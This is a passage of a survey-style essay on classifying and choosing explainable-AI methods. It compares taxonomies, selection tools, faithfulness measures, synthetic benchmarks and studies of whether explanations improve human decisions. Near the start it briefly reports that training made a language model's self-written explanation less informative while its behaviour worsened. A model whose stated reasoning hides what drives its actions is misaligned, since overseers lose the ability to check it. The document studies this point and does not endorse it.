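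The type of black box no longer distinguishes methods, because every entry would be a deep neural network. Wei and colleagues propose sorting methods by the access they need instead, from text alone, to token probabilities, to gradients or attention values. This would help an employee whose bank rents a model over the internet, since most such services don't reveal gradients. The data type doesn't distinguish methods either, because both the input and the output are text. Wei and colleagues replace it with the size of the text units, meaning whether a method scores words or paragraphs of the prompt and whether it explains one token or a whole sentence of the response.

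The classification does not record what produces the explanation. In 2018 this hardly mattered, because the explanation nearly always came from separate software. When the model writes its own explanation, the same training shapes both its answers and its explanation, and Google's training run shows that this can make the explanation less informative while the behaviour gets worse. A MExGen score can be wrong for many reasons, but the model's developer can't change it just by training the model to word its reasons differently.

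## How the cases compare and how other classifications sort them

This table compares the seven cases. The columns for problem, model, data and form correspond to the four dimensions of the 2018 classification, and the last two columns are additions.

| Case | Problem | Model | Data | Form of explanation | Access to the model | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trepan | Model explanation | Neural network | Tabular | Decision tree | Unlimited queries | Researchers who had trained the network |
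| One applicant | Outcome explanation | Boosted trees | Tabular | Feature weights or rules | Unlimited queries | The applicant or the lender |
| Heatmaps | Outcome explanation | Deep neural network | Images | Heatmap | Usually the internals | Developers and doctors |
| COMPAS | Inspection | Secret formula | Tabular | Error rates, a regression, a curve for age | A fixed list of scores | Journalists and researchers |
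| Pneumonia | Transparent design | Additive model | Tabular | Curves that add up | Complete, including training | Doctors and hospitals |
| Phone contract | Outcome explanation | Secret credit score | Tabular | Plain language, perhaps a counterfactual | None for the customer | The refused customer |
| Language models | Outcome explanation, inspection | Language model | Text | Scores for parts of the prompt, prose, labelled units | From text alone to all the weights | Users and developers |

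In several of these cases, an explanation identified a feature, but people needed other knowledge to judge whether the model was right to use it. For example, researchers needed the training photographs to interpret the heatmaps of doctors and nurses, and the pneumonia model's term for asthma looked dangerous only to someone who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics.

### Access and audience

Outsiders couldn't draw an accumulated local effects plot for COMPAS because they couldn't get the model's output for altered records. A lender could easily draw one for its own boosted trees. By the 2018 dimensions, the plot would still suit COMPAS perfectly, since it inspects a model, works on tabular data and needs no access to the model's internals.

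The cases involve at least four levels of access: a fixed list of past outputs, new queries, the model's internals, and control over training. The distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods only separates methods that need the internals from those that don't.

The 2018 dimensions also can't distinguish the refused phone customer from a developer who wants to know why the same model refused her. Both have an outcome explanation problem with tabular data. A SHAP plot might satisfy the developer, but the legal experts who saw such plots for a refused loan found them hard to understand. Guidotti and colleagues discuss the reader's time and expertise, but their tables have no column for either.

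Work in this field often neglects its audience. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021), Langer and colleagues complain that much of the earlier research developed new methods without checking whether they met anyone's needs, except perhaps those of developers. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a review of how systems present explanations, finds that designers still often treat presentation as secondary.

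### One method, several labels

Other researchers have classified the same methods differently. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contain or discuss such classifications. He chose papers he considered representative and did not search systematically. He found four approaches:

| Approach | What it sorts by | Typical categories | Whom Speith recommends it to |
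|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning | How a method gets information from the model | Altering inputs, using the model's structure, combining other explanations | People who develop methods |
| Result | What a method produces | Feature importance, surrogates, examples | People who choose a method for an application |
| Conceptual | Several separate dimensions | Post hoc or readable from the start, agnostic or specific, local or global | People who want an overview of the field |
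| Mixed | Elements of all three | Simplification, feature relevance, visual, local | Newcomers |

The 2018 classification is closest to the conceptual approach, since its four dimensions are separate.

Speith then looked up well-known methods in several of the papers. The table below shows how Belle and Papantonis (2021), McDermid and colleagues (2021), and Samek and Müller (2019) label four methods. "Perturbation" means altering the input and watching the output.

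| Method | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Simplification | Feature importance, by perturbation | Surrogate |
| Counterfactual explanations | Local explanation | Example | – |
| Integrated Gradients | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by gradients | Perturbation |
| DeepLIFT | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by perturbation | Use of the model's structure |

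Some of these differences are only in wording. For example, "simplification" here means building a surrogate, although a newcomer might think it means simplifying the black box itself.

McDermid and colleagues say that DeepLIFT works by perturbation and Integrated Gradients doesn't, while Samek and Müller say the opposite. Both positions are defensible because perturbation is only part of how each method works. Integrated Gradients runs the network on a series of altered pictures between the baseline and the original, but it also computes the gradient at each one. DeepLIFT compares the input with a reference input, but it also passes quantities back through the network's layers.

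The mixed approach makes such conflicts especially likely because its categories describe different properties, and one method can have several of them. The four lowest categories are simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. LIME fits all four because it builds a simpler model, gives features weights, can show the result as a picture and explains a single case. But the papers show the categories as separate boxes on one level, which suggests that each method belongs in only one.

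Two of the four mixed classifications go further and allow visual and local explanations only for model-agnostic methods. Grad-CAM produces a picture that explains one prediction, but it is model-specific, so these two classifications can show it only as a feature relevance method. Speith rightly calls this exclusion unfounded. He still recommends the mixed approach to newcomers because these papers cover so many methods, but newcomers are the readers least likely to notice the mistake.

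### What the main alternatives changed

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) sorts methods for deep networks by what they explain. An explanation of processing shows why an input led to an output, like a record of the steps a program took. An explanation of representation shows what information the network contains, like a description of a program's data structures. The third category covers networks designed to produce explanations themselves.

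Surrogate trees, LIME and heatmaps all fall into the processing category, so a lender couldn't use this scheme to find a method that explains the whole model rather than the decision on one applicant. Gilpin and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme is coarser than the 2018 scheme. They wanted to show which evaluation suits which kind of explanation. For example, one can compare a surrogate's outputs with the model's, but an explanation of what a single layer represents has no outputs to compare.

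Gilpin and colleagues' scheme suits language models better than the 2018 one does. It has categories for sparse autoencoders, which explain representation, and for models that write reasons for their answers, which produce their own explanations. Gilpin and colleagues already describe image networks that write a "because" sentence after making a decision. They also warn that an unreasonable explanation from such a system may mean that either the decision or the explanation was bad.

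Arrieta and colleagues use the mixed approach in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. According to Speith, they first separate readable models from post hoc methods, then agnostic from specific methods, and then divide by kind of explanation. They allow visual and local explanations for both agnostic and specific methods. They also add a category for methods that modify a network's architecture to make it easier to explain. Class activation mapping would fit there, because it replaces a network's later layers and requires retraining. The 2018 survey's entry lists it only as a heatmap method, without indicating that it changes the model.

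Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, reviewed more than 200 articles. They sort methods by scope, stage, type of prediction problem, input data and output format (numerical, rules, textual, visual or mixed). They added output format with the audience in mind. Developers want explanations that accurately reflect the model's logic, and rules work well for this, whereas lay people prefer a story about which features mattered most.

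The explanators in the 2018 survey had already covered much of the format in more detail, although Vilone and Longo present format as something no earlier classification had considered. Format can also separate methods that do nearly the same thing. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both divide a prediction among the features, but SHAP counts as numerical and Integrated Gradients as visual. The difference is mostly in the display, since a heatmap consists of numbers shown as colours.

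Individual entries can be misleading too. Vilone and Longo list SHAP as a global method for pictures, so a lender looking for a local method for tabular data would miss it and find only its variant for tree models. Feature Tweaking calculates how much a record would have to change to reverse a random forest's prediction, but they list it under numerical explanations, where an applicant looking for counterfactuals wouldn't think to look.

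Bodria and colleagues start with the type of data, because users know that before they know anything about explanation methods. The user then chooses from the types of explanation available for that data. For tabular data, these are feature importance, rules, prototypes and counterfactuals, and for images they include heatmaps and concepts. This is probably the easiest of these schemes for a lender to use, but an auditor who wants a curve showing how a score changes with age would find no obvious category for it.

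The most unusual alternative is by Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*. They ask whether a method assumes that a true explanation exists independently of the person reading it, and how much of it people can know. Four methods that all produce heatmaps end up in four different groups:

| Method | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Logical positivist | The gradient is the explanation, and anyone with the model can calculate it |
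| Grad-CAM | Contemporary realist | Its inventors justify it by how well it locates objects |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the pixels | Interpretive | Its inventors justify it by how the pictures look to people |
| Integrated Gradients | Postmodern | It explains a picture only in relation to a baseline |

The group names won't help a lender, and Mattioli and colleagues concede that this much philosophy may be unnecessary in everyday practice. The column of reasons is more useful because it shows what evidence each method rests on. For example, Grad-CAM's evidence looks weak because its heatmaps still located the animals when the network mistook the picture for an airliner. However, Mattioli and colleagues place SHAP in the same group as Grad-CAM, although SHAP also explains a prediction only relative to a baseline. They argue that SHAP's baseline isn't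 arbitrary because it comes from the training data. Other people would find it hard to apply such a fine distinction consistently.

### The four problems in 312 papers

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, kept the four problems of the 2018 classification. They searched the proceedings of twelve large computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for titles containing forms of "explain", "explanation" or "interpret". Of the papers they found, 312 introduced an explanation method. A paper could count under several problems, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The numbers of papers below are estimates from those percentages:

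| Problem | Share of the 312 papers | Approximate number | Share of the 77 entries in the 2018 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome explanation | 64% | 200 | 29% |
| Inspection | 30% | 94 | 26% |
| Transparent design | 13% | 41 | 13% |
| Model explanation | 5% | 16 | 32% |

Model explanation was the largest group in the 2018 survey and is the smallest here, partly because the two collections cover different years and types of data. More than half of the survey's model explanation entries date from before 2010, while Nauta and colleagues included nothing from before 2014. About 64% of the survey's entries were for tabular data, compared with 22% of the 312 papers. Images account for 41% of the papers and text for 31%, and surrogates for a whole model are much harder to build for these than for tabular data.

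Searching by title also affects the counts. The search would have missed *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, which is about model explanation, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced Integrated Gradients, because neither title contains any of the search words. The table is therefore more reliable as evidence that outcome explanation dominated these conferences than as a measure of the exact proportions.

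Nauta and colleagues also recorded how each method produces its explanation. In 49% of the papers, the researchers built something into the model to make it easier to interpret, but only 13% of the papers count as transparent design. Many of the others probably describe networks that show which parts of the input they weighted most heavily, but whose other calculations are unreadable. The four problems have no separate category for a black box with a partial explanation built in, such as these networks or, more recently, language models with some named concepts and some unnamed units.

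Two reasonable classifications can conflict over counterfactuals. Bodria and colleagues made them a separate type of explanation. Nauta and colleagues did not, because a counterfactual answers a different question but can take the form of a rule, a text or an example. A scheme can avoid this conflict by classifying the question an explanation answers separately from the form it takes.

### One large scheme or several small ones

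Speith proposes a merged scheme with separate dimensions. He keeps the three conceptual distinctions and adds functioning, result, output format, data type and type of prediction problem. A method can have more than one value in a dimension, so LIME can be both a surrogate and a feature relevance method. This would remove much of the disagreement over labels.

The merged scheme still puts counterfactuals and the concept-based method TCAV together under feature relevance. But an applicant can learn from a counterfactual what would have had to be different, while a developer can use TCAV to measure how much a class depends on a concept such as stripes. Speith suggests adding subcategories to separate them. If researchers keep adding subcategories, the scheme may become too large to give an overview, which is Speith's objection to a list by Sokol and Flach with more than 30 dimensions.

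Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) carried out a much larger merger in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on more than 70 surveys. Their scheme follows the steps of building an explanation system. It starts with the problem definition, including the task and how readable the model already is. It then covers the explanator's properties, such as its input, its output and whether users can interact with it. The last part covers quality measures, which may require no people, ordinary people or a test of the complete system in real use.

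Small errors are hard to avoid when merging so many sources, and readers of the merged scheme are unlikely to check for them. Schwalbe and Finzel use "explanator" for the component that produces explanations, whereas in the 2018 survey it means the form of the explanation. They also describe the 2018 survey as a collection of model-agnostic methods for tabular data, although 18 of its entries are for images and many are specific to one type of model.

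The merger also covers access and audience only partly. It includes "portability", meaning whether a method needs the model's internals, but that alone doesn't distinguish someone who can query a model from someone who has only a list of outputs. Schwalbe and Finzel explicitly leave the recipient's background out of scope.

The alternative is to build small schemes for particular users. *XAIR*, for example, arranges research on explanations by the steps of software development. Other classifications cover only medicine, or even only computational pathology. Langer and colleagues connect technical dimensions to the people who need explanations. According to Speith's summary of their work, someone affected by a decision will probably care more about local explanations than a regulator will, because the regulator wants to prevent discrimination in general.

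Small schemes are easier to read, but a lender might need one for its applicants, another for its developers and a third for its regulator. If each scheme gave LIME different labels, classifications would disagree even more than Speith found.

A large shared scheme seems better for recording what access each method needs, and small schemes for recording which audiences it suits. Anyone can find out what access a method needs by trying to run it. LIME needs new queries and Grad-CAM needs gradients, whoever uses them, so it makes sense to record this once in a shared scheme. Whether an explanation suits a refused customer depends on the customer as well as the method, and there is little evidence about it. Only 22% of the 312 papers included tests on people, and 23% of those tests involved experts in the relevant field, or about 16 papers. An audience column in a shared scheme would therefore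 be mostly guesses. People who build a scheme for one group of users can test explanations on that group and take the technical facts about each method from the shared scheme.

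## Choosing a method and finding gaps with a classification

Guidotti and colleagues wanted their 2018 classification to help researchers find suitable methods and to put the field's open questions in perspective. Other researchers have since built classifications into software that searches for methods, which makes it easier to see how well such a search works.

### Classifications as software

AI Explainability 360 is an open-source toolkit from IBM Research with eight explanation methods. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, arranged the methods in a small decision tree of questions:

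- Does the user want one fixed explanation, or one that changes in response to follow-up questions?
- Should it explain the data or the model?
- Should it cover one prediction or the whole model?
- Should it come from a model that is readable or explains itself, or from a post hoc method?
- If it is post hoc and covers one prediction, should it refer to features or to similar cases? If it covers the whole model, should it be a surrogate or a visualisation?

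They take three people with an interest in a bank's loan model through the tree:

| Person | Choices in the tree | Method | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | One prediction, post hoc, features | CEM | The features that were enough for the refusal, and what had to be absent |
| Loan officer | One prediction, post hoc, similar cases | ProtoDash | Similar past applicants |
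| Bank executive | Whole model, post hoc, surrogate | ProfWeight | A readable model, trained with the help of the complex one |

These paths take account of who is asking, which the 2018 tables don't. But they end at a single method mainly because the toolkit is so small. Arya and colleagues also place well-known methods from outside the toolkit in the tree, and LIME, SHAP, heatmaps and counterfactuals are all on the applicant's branch. The applicant wants to know what to change, and he can learn that only from the counterfactuals among these four.

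The tree also has no question about how much access the user has to the model. The toolkit's code groups CEM with methods that generally need a model's internals. A bank that buys its scores from a vendor could therefore answer every question correctly and arrive at a method it can't run.

A question mark in the tree means that the toolkit has no method for that branch, but methods may exist elsewhere. None of the toolkit's eight methods visualises a whole model, for example, although partial dependence plots have done this since 2001. Arya and colleagues suggest that their classification can help identify where the field needs more methods, but the question marks alone are not enough to show this.

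Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PnPXAI*, automated more of the search. Their software detects a neural network's architecture, then uses a table to find the methods that suit both the architecture and the type of data. One of their examples is ResNet50, a convolutional network, in a system that answers questions about pictures, so a suitable method has to handle both images and text. Four of the 14 methods in the table are unsuitable because Grad-CAM and its guided variant don't handle text, and two others work only on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The software suggests nine methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and six others that use gradients or pass the output back through the layers. A tenth method, FullGrad, should also qualify according to the table.

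The search removes about a third of the methods and leaves nine, all of which score parts of the input. Krishna and colleagues found that such methods often disagree, so the user still has to choose among the nine. PnPXAI helps by tuning each method's settings, such as how LIME divides a picture into patches, and by scoring the results for correctness, stability and compactness.

Choosing a method from the table can also exclude good ones. Kim and colleagues explained a network that predicts kidney injury from 79 patient features. They compared four methods by how many known medical markers of kidney injury each ranked highly, and LIME and Integrated Gradients did best. But the table doesn't list Integrated Gradients for tabular data, so someone relying on the table would have missed it.

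Kim and colleagues also surveyed 31 researchers and developers, who rated their satisfaction with the automatic recommendations 4.13 out of 5, the highest score of any feature. This shows that people want help with choosing, but not that the recommendations were good, because nobody compared them with what the participants would otherwise have used.

*VirtualXAI* (Makridis, Koukos and colleagues, 2025), a third tool, recommends whatever method scored well on similar datasets. Part of the score is for how understandable the explanations are, but those ratings come from 100 users simulated by a language model. The simulated users preferred partial dependence plots in nearly every field. Even a clear partial dependence plot can't replace a local explanation for a refused applicant.

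### How people choose in practice

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Participants could give several reasons for their choice of method:

| Reason | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% | 18 |
| Popular | 47.1% | 16 |
| Backed by rigorous research | 29.4% | 10 |

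The two most common reasons have little to do with whether a method suits the problem. Eight people said they hadn't known which method to choose, and nine said they hadn't known how to set its parameters. Feature attribution was by far the most common type of explanation, but the 24 people who used it named 16 different techniques. If a classification had led all of them to feature attribution, they would still have had most of the decision to make.

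Many also had no good way to tell whether they had chosen well. Fifteen didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The most common check was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which has the same weakness as choosing by intuition.

The sample is small, so each person accounts for about three percentage points. It may also be biased towards people who found explanations useful, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone in it had experience with these methods, so newcomers may find the choice even harder.

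The same paper analyses 617 papers on explainability from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed new methods, 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a study with users. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer yes-or-no questions about the papers. They checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 88%. Errors at that rate hardly matter for the 77%, but they could matter for the smaller figures. If the model wrongly identified a user study in one paper in twenty, these mistakes would account for almost half of the 11%. The analysis also left out research on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

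Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers should put definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods. They discuss three opposing views:

- Existing methods may be too flawed to build a theory on, so it would be better to discard them and explore new ones. They reply that foundations can consist of clear goals and tests for future methods.
- New methods may help practitioners sooner. They reply that a shared theory would save more effort in the long run.
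- Agreement may emerge from trial and error, as it did in deep learning. They reply that deep learning had benchmarks on which everyone could see progress, and explainability has none.

The third reply is the most convincing, because trial and error works only if people can recognise an error. The second objection is harder to dismiss, because 26 of the 34 people in their own survey said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, despite the lack of an agreed theory. Some may have been mistaken, since earlier work found that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

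### Letting a language model choose

Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that users shouldn't have to choose a method at all. Their argument has three steps:

1. Different methods answer different questions, so only some of them can resolve a particular uncertainty.
2. People express uncertainty in ordinary language, but explanation software expects them to select a method. They therefore have to translate one into the other.
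3. Most people can't do this reliably, because they would need to know what each method does.

In symbols, $E$ is the set of available methods and $\omega = (x, y, \phi)$ is the user's situation, made up of the input $x$, the model's output $y$ and the gap in the user's understanding $\phi$. The methods that would close the gap form a subset $E^*(\omega)$. The selection problem occurs when the chosen method $\hat{e}$ is outside it:

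$$\hat{e} \notin E^*(\omega).$$

The user's purpose is part of the gap. Two applicants who both ask "Why did you refuse me?" may need different explanations if one wants to reapply and the other suspects discrimination.

Vlases and Morrison propose using a language model to pass a user's question to a suitable explanation method. Their sketch for medical imaging uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among four methods by matching the question to the types of question each method is known to answer. The model could also prompt the user to state their purpose before it chooses.

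The researchers who made the proposal haven't tested it. They suggest comparing it with an interface where users pick the method themselves, and testing whether users choose as badly as the third step assumes. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues gives that step some support, since even experienced people often didn't know which method to choose.

The proposal also still needs a classification, because someone has to give the language model a list of which methods answer which questions. If that list is wrong, the user may get a fluent answer to the wrong question and never learn that there were alternatives. Routing works best between methods that clearly differ, such as a heatmap and a counterfactual, and would help much less in choosing among the nine similar methods for ResNet50.

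### Measures that rank explanations in opposite order

The obvious way to choose among similar methods is to measure which is most faithful to the model. But there are many measures of faithfulness, and they can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three common ones. Two of them are easy to compare. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for an input $x$, and let $R$ be the features that an explanation names. The input $x^{R}$ keeps only those features, and $x^{\setminus R}$ keeps everything else. Then

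$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, meaning that the score changes little when only the features in the explanation are kept, and high comprehensiveness, meaning that the score falls when those features are removed.

Suppose a lender's model starts with a refusal probability of 0.1. It adds 0.5 if the applicant has high debts, missed payments or both, and 0.3 for a short time in the current job. An applicant with all three problems has a probability of 0.9. One explanation names her debts and another names her job:

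| Feature named | Score with only this feature | Score without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debts | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Short time in job | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The first explanation is better by sufficiency, and the second is better by comprehensiveness. Removing the debts has no effect because the missed payments are enough to add the 0.5. The results differ, though neither measure is wrong, because sufficiency tests whether a feature is enough for the refusal and comprehensiveness tests whether the refusal depends on it.

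Shanklin and colleagues write measures of this kind in a common form,

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\ell(\omega)],$$

where $\nu$ determines which altered inputs $\omega$ one compares with the original, $\ell$ assesses how well the model's response to each fits the explanation $e$, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments, usually by averaging. They show that eight existing measures fit this form and differ only in these three choices. In their view, "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone says what the explanation claims, and the explanation's purpose can help to settle that.

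Shanklin and colleagues use as their test case the notice that US lenders must send to applicants they refuse, stating the "principal reasons". The official interpretation requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among groups of related features, and reports the groups with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open.

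Such choices can change the main reason a lender gives, even for the same model and applicant. In the lender's example, if the reference profile has none of the three problems, its probability and the applicant's differ by 0.8. The Shapley values are 0.3 for the job and 0.25 each for debts and missed payments, which share 0.5. If the notice had room for only one reason, the lender would list the job. If the lender instead combined debts and missed payments into one factor, "credit problems", that factor would get 0.5 and the lender would list it instead.

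### Tests with known answers

Another approach is to build an artificial task in which researchers can work out the true explanation and see which method comes closest. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, tested nine methods in this way. For images, they used silhouettes of artificial birds and trained a network to tell 47 kinds apart. They defined the true importance of a part, such as a wing, as the change in the network's output when they removed it:

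$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j),$$

where $S_j$ is the part. The original bird dataset includes pictures with missing parts in the training data, so that a bird without wings is nothing unusual to the network. This avoids a common weakness of tests that remove features from real data.

Each method's heatmap was compared with the truth using three measures. Overlap is 1 for a perfect match. Separation measures how well the heatmap distinguishes relevant areas from others, and random guessing scores 0.5. Divergence is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the two distributions differ more.

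| Method | Overlap | Separation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 1.22 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 1.55 |
| RISE (random masks) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 1.92 |
| Plain gradients | 0.38 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | 1.91 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.56 | 1.90 |

LIME is the worst method by overlap and the best by the other two measures. It starts by dividing the picture into patches, which separates the bird from the background, but it is poor at finding which parts of the bird matter. So even when the correct explanation is known, the ranking of methods depends on how closeness to it is measured.

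The results also changed with the data. RISE had the best overlap on time series (0.52). On tabular data, plain gradients did best (0.98), followed by LORE (0.78), and LIME was last (0.56). The tabular result is less impressive than it looks because the test defined a feature's true importance as the change in output after lowering the feature by one step out of a hundred, which is very nearly the definition of a gradient. SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the record with a distant baseline, so this test penalises them for measuring something different.

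The true importance of each part in the bird test also depends on the researchers' choice to remove one part at a time. The same rule would give debts and missed payments a true importance of zero each in the lender's model, although together they account for most of the refusal.

Chaszczewicz (2023) warns in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that success on artificial data may not carry over to real data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues accept this and recommend using tests on artificial data alongside evaluations in real applications. Their results seem most useful for ruling methods out. For example, Kernel SHAP had an overlap of only 0.007 on time series, probably because it treated every moment as an independent feature.

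### Whether explanations improve decisions

Someone choosing a method for doctors or loan officers may care less about these scores than about whether the explanations lead to better decisions. The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. Adding explanations made no significant difference. *Explain To Decide* (2023), an earlier and smaller meta-analysis, reports a similar result. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone, but not significantly better than people given the advice without explanations.

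An average can hide cases where explanations help. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found that heatmaps helped experts in visual inspection tasks. But *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed data on dermatologists and found that explanations did not improve on plain advice. Having the doctors and the AI judge independently, with a tiebreaker when they disagreed, raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

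One reason for the mixed results may be that many explanations tell people little they don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments and found that explanations helped people detect deceptive texts but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained little useful information beyond what people could see for themselves. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing the explanation that adds the most to what they can already do. A classification by model and data type can't show which explanation that is.

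Another possible reason is that participants rarely found out whether they had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. They then compared people using AI with the better of the two alone:

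| Condition | Effect sizes | Effect | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Feedback made little difference when there were no explanations, which suggests that explanations help once people can learn when to trust the AI. But none of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Feedback would also be hard to provide in lending, because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

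Without such learning, explanations may simply make advice more persuasive. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed AI advice more often when it came with a written explanation, and the increase was about the same for right and wrong advice. They made better use of the advice overall, but the explanations did not appear to help them recognise mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written to persuade.

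All these experiments concern people who make decisions with AI. They don't show whether an explanation helps a refused customer contest a decision, or helps a developer find a shortcut the model has learned. An explanation that doesn't improve a loan officer's accuracy could still be useful for either purpose.

### The gaps named in 2018

In principle, an empty cell in a table of methods marks a gap. In practice, the cell may be empty because the survey missed a method or listed it elsewhere, or because nobody needs one. Guidotti and colleagues identified their open questions mostly by reading the literature, and most of these concern the whole field rather than one cell. This is how they stand in 2026:

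| Gap in 2018 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreed definition of an explanation | Open |
| No measure of how comprehensible an explanation is | Partly filled |
| Black boxes that use hidden features | Open |
| Explanations for recommender systems | Active research, but unclear how far the gap is filled |
| Learning from explanations | Partly filled |
| Data other than tables, images and text | Largely filled for time series and networks |

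Moshkovitz and colleagues still find no consensus about what counts as an explanation, but some types of explanation now have precise definitions. Counterfactual explanations, for example, have a clear mathematical goal, so one can test whether a method achieves it. If each type has its own definition, a single definition for all of them may not be necessary.

In 2018 Guidotti and colleagues found no experiments on how long people take to understand an explanation. The study of rules about imaginary aliens measured this a year later, and the apartment-price experiments tested whether people could predict a model's output. But these results are for particular explanations and readers, and there is still no standard scale on which a lender could compare a SHAP plot with a list of rules.

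Hidden features are still a problem, as they were for the analyses of COMPAS, which lacked the questionnaire answers. A duty to disclose may help more than better algorithms. An example is the European court's requirement that people can find out which of their data a company used.

Guidotti and colleagues wanted recommender systems to give the reasons for every suggestion. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) cites research that describes such explanations as crucial for users to understand and trust a recommendation. However, trust is a questionable goal, because a shop could increase it by giving reasons that had no influence on the recommendation.

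Learning from explanations has advanced beyond the 2018 example, a program that learned to play a Mario game from explanations instead of records of earlier games. TED, a method in IBM's toolkit, trains a model on past decisions and the reasons people gave for them. For a new loan application, the model predicts both the decision and the reason, in loan officers' language. The reasons are easy to read, but the model predicts them like any other label. They indicate what an officer would probably have written, which may differ from what determined the model's decision.

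The clearest progress is on new types of data. PnPXAI now covers time series such as heart recordings, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared five methods on their artificial series. For network data, Chaszczewicz describes GNNExplainer, which finds a small part of a network that most influences a prediction. A bank could use such a method to see which links between accounts led a model to flag fraud. She also finds that these newer methods, like heatmaps before them, had promising demonstrations followed by evaluations that contradict one another.
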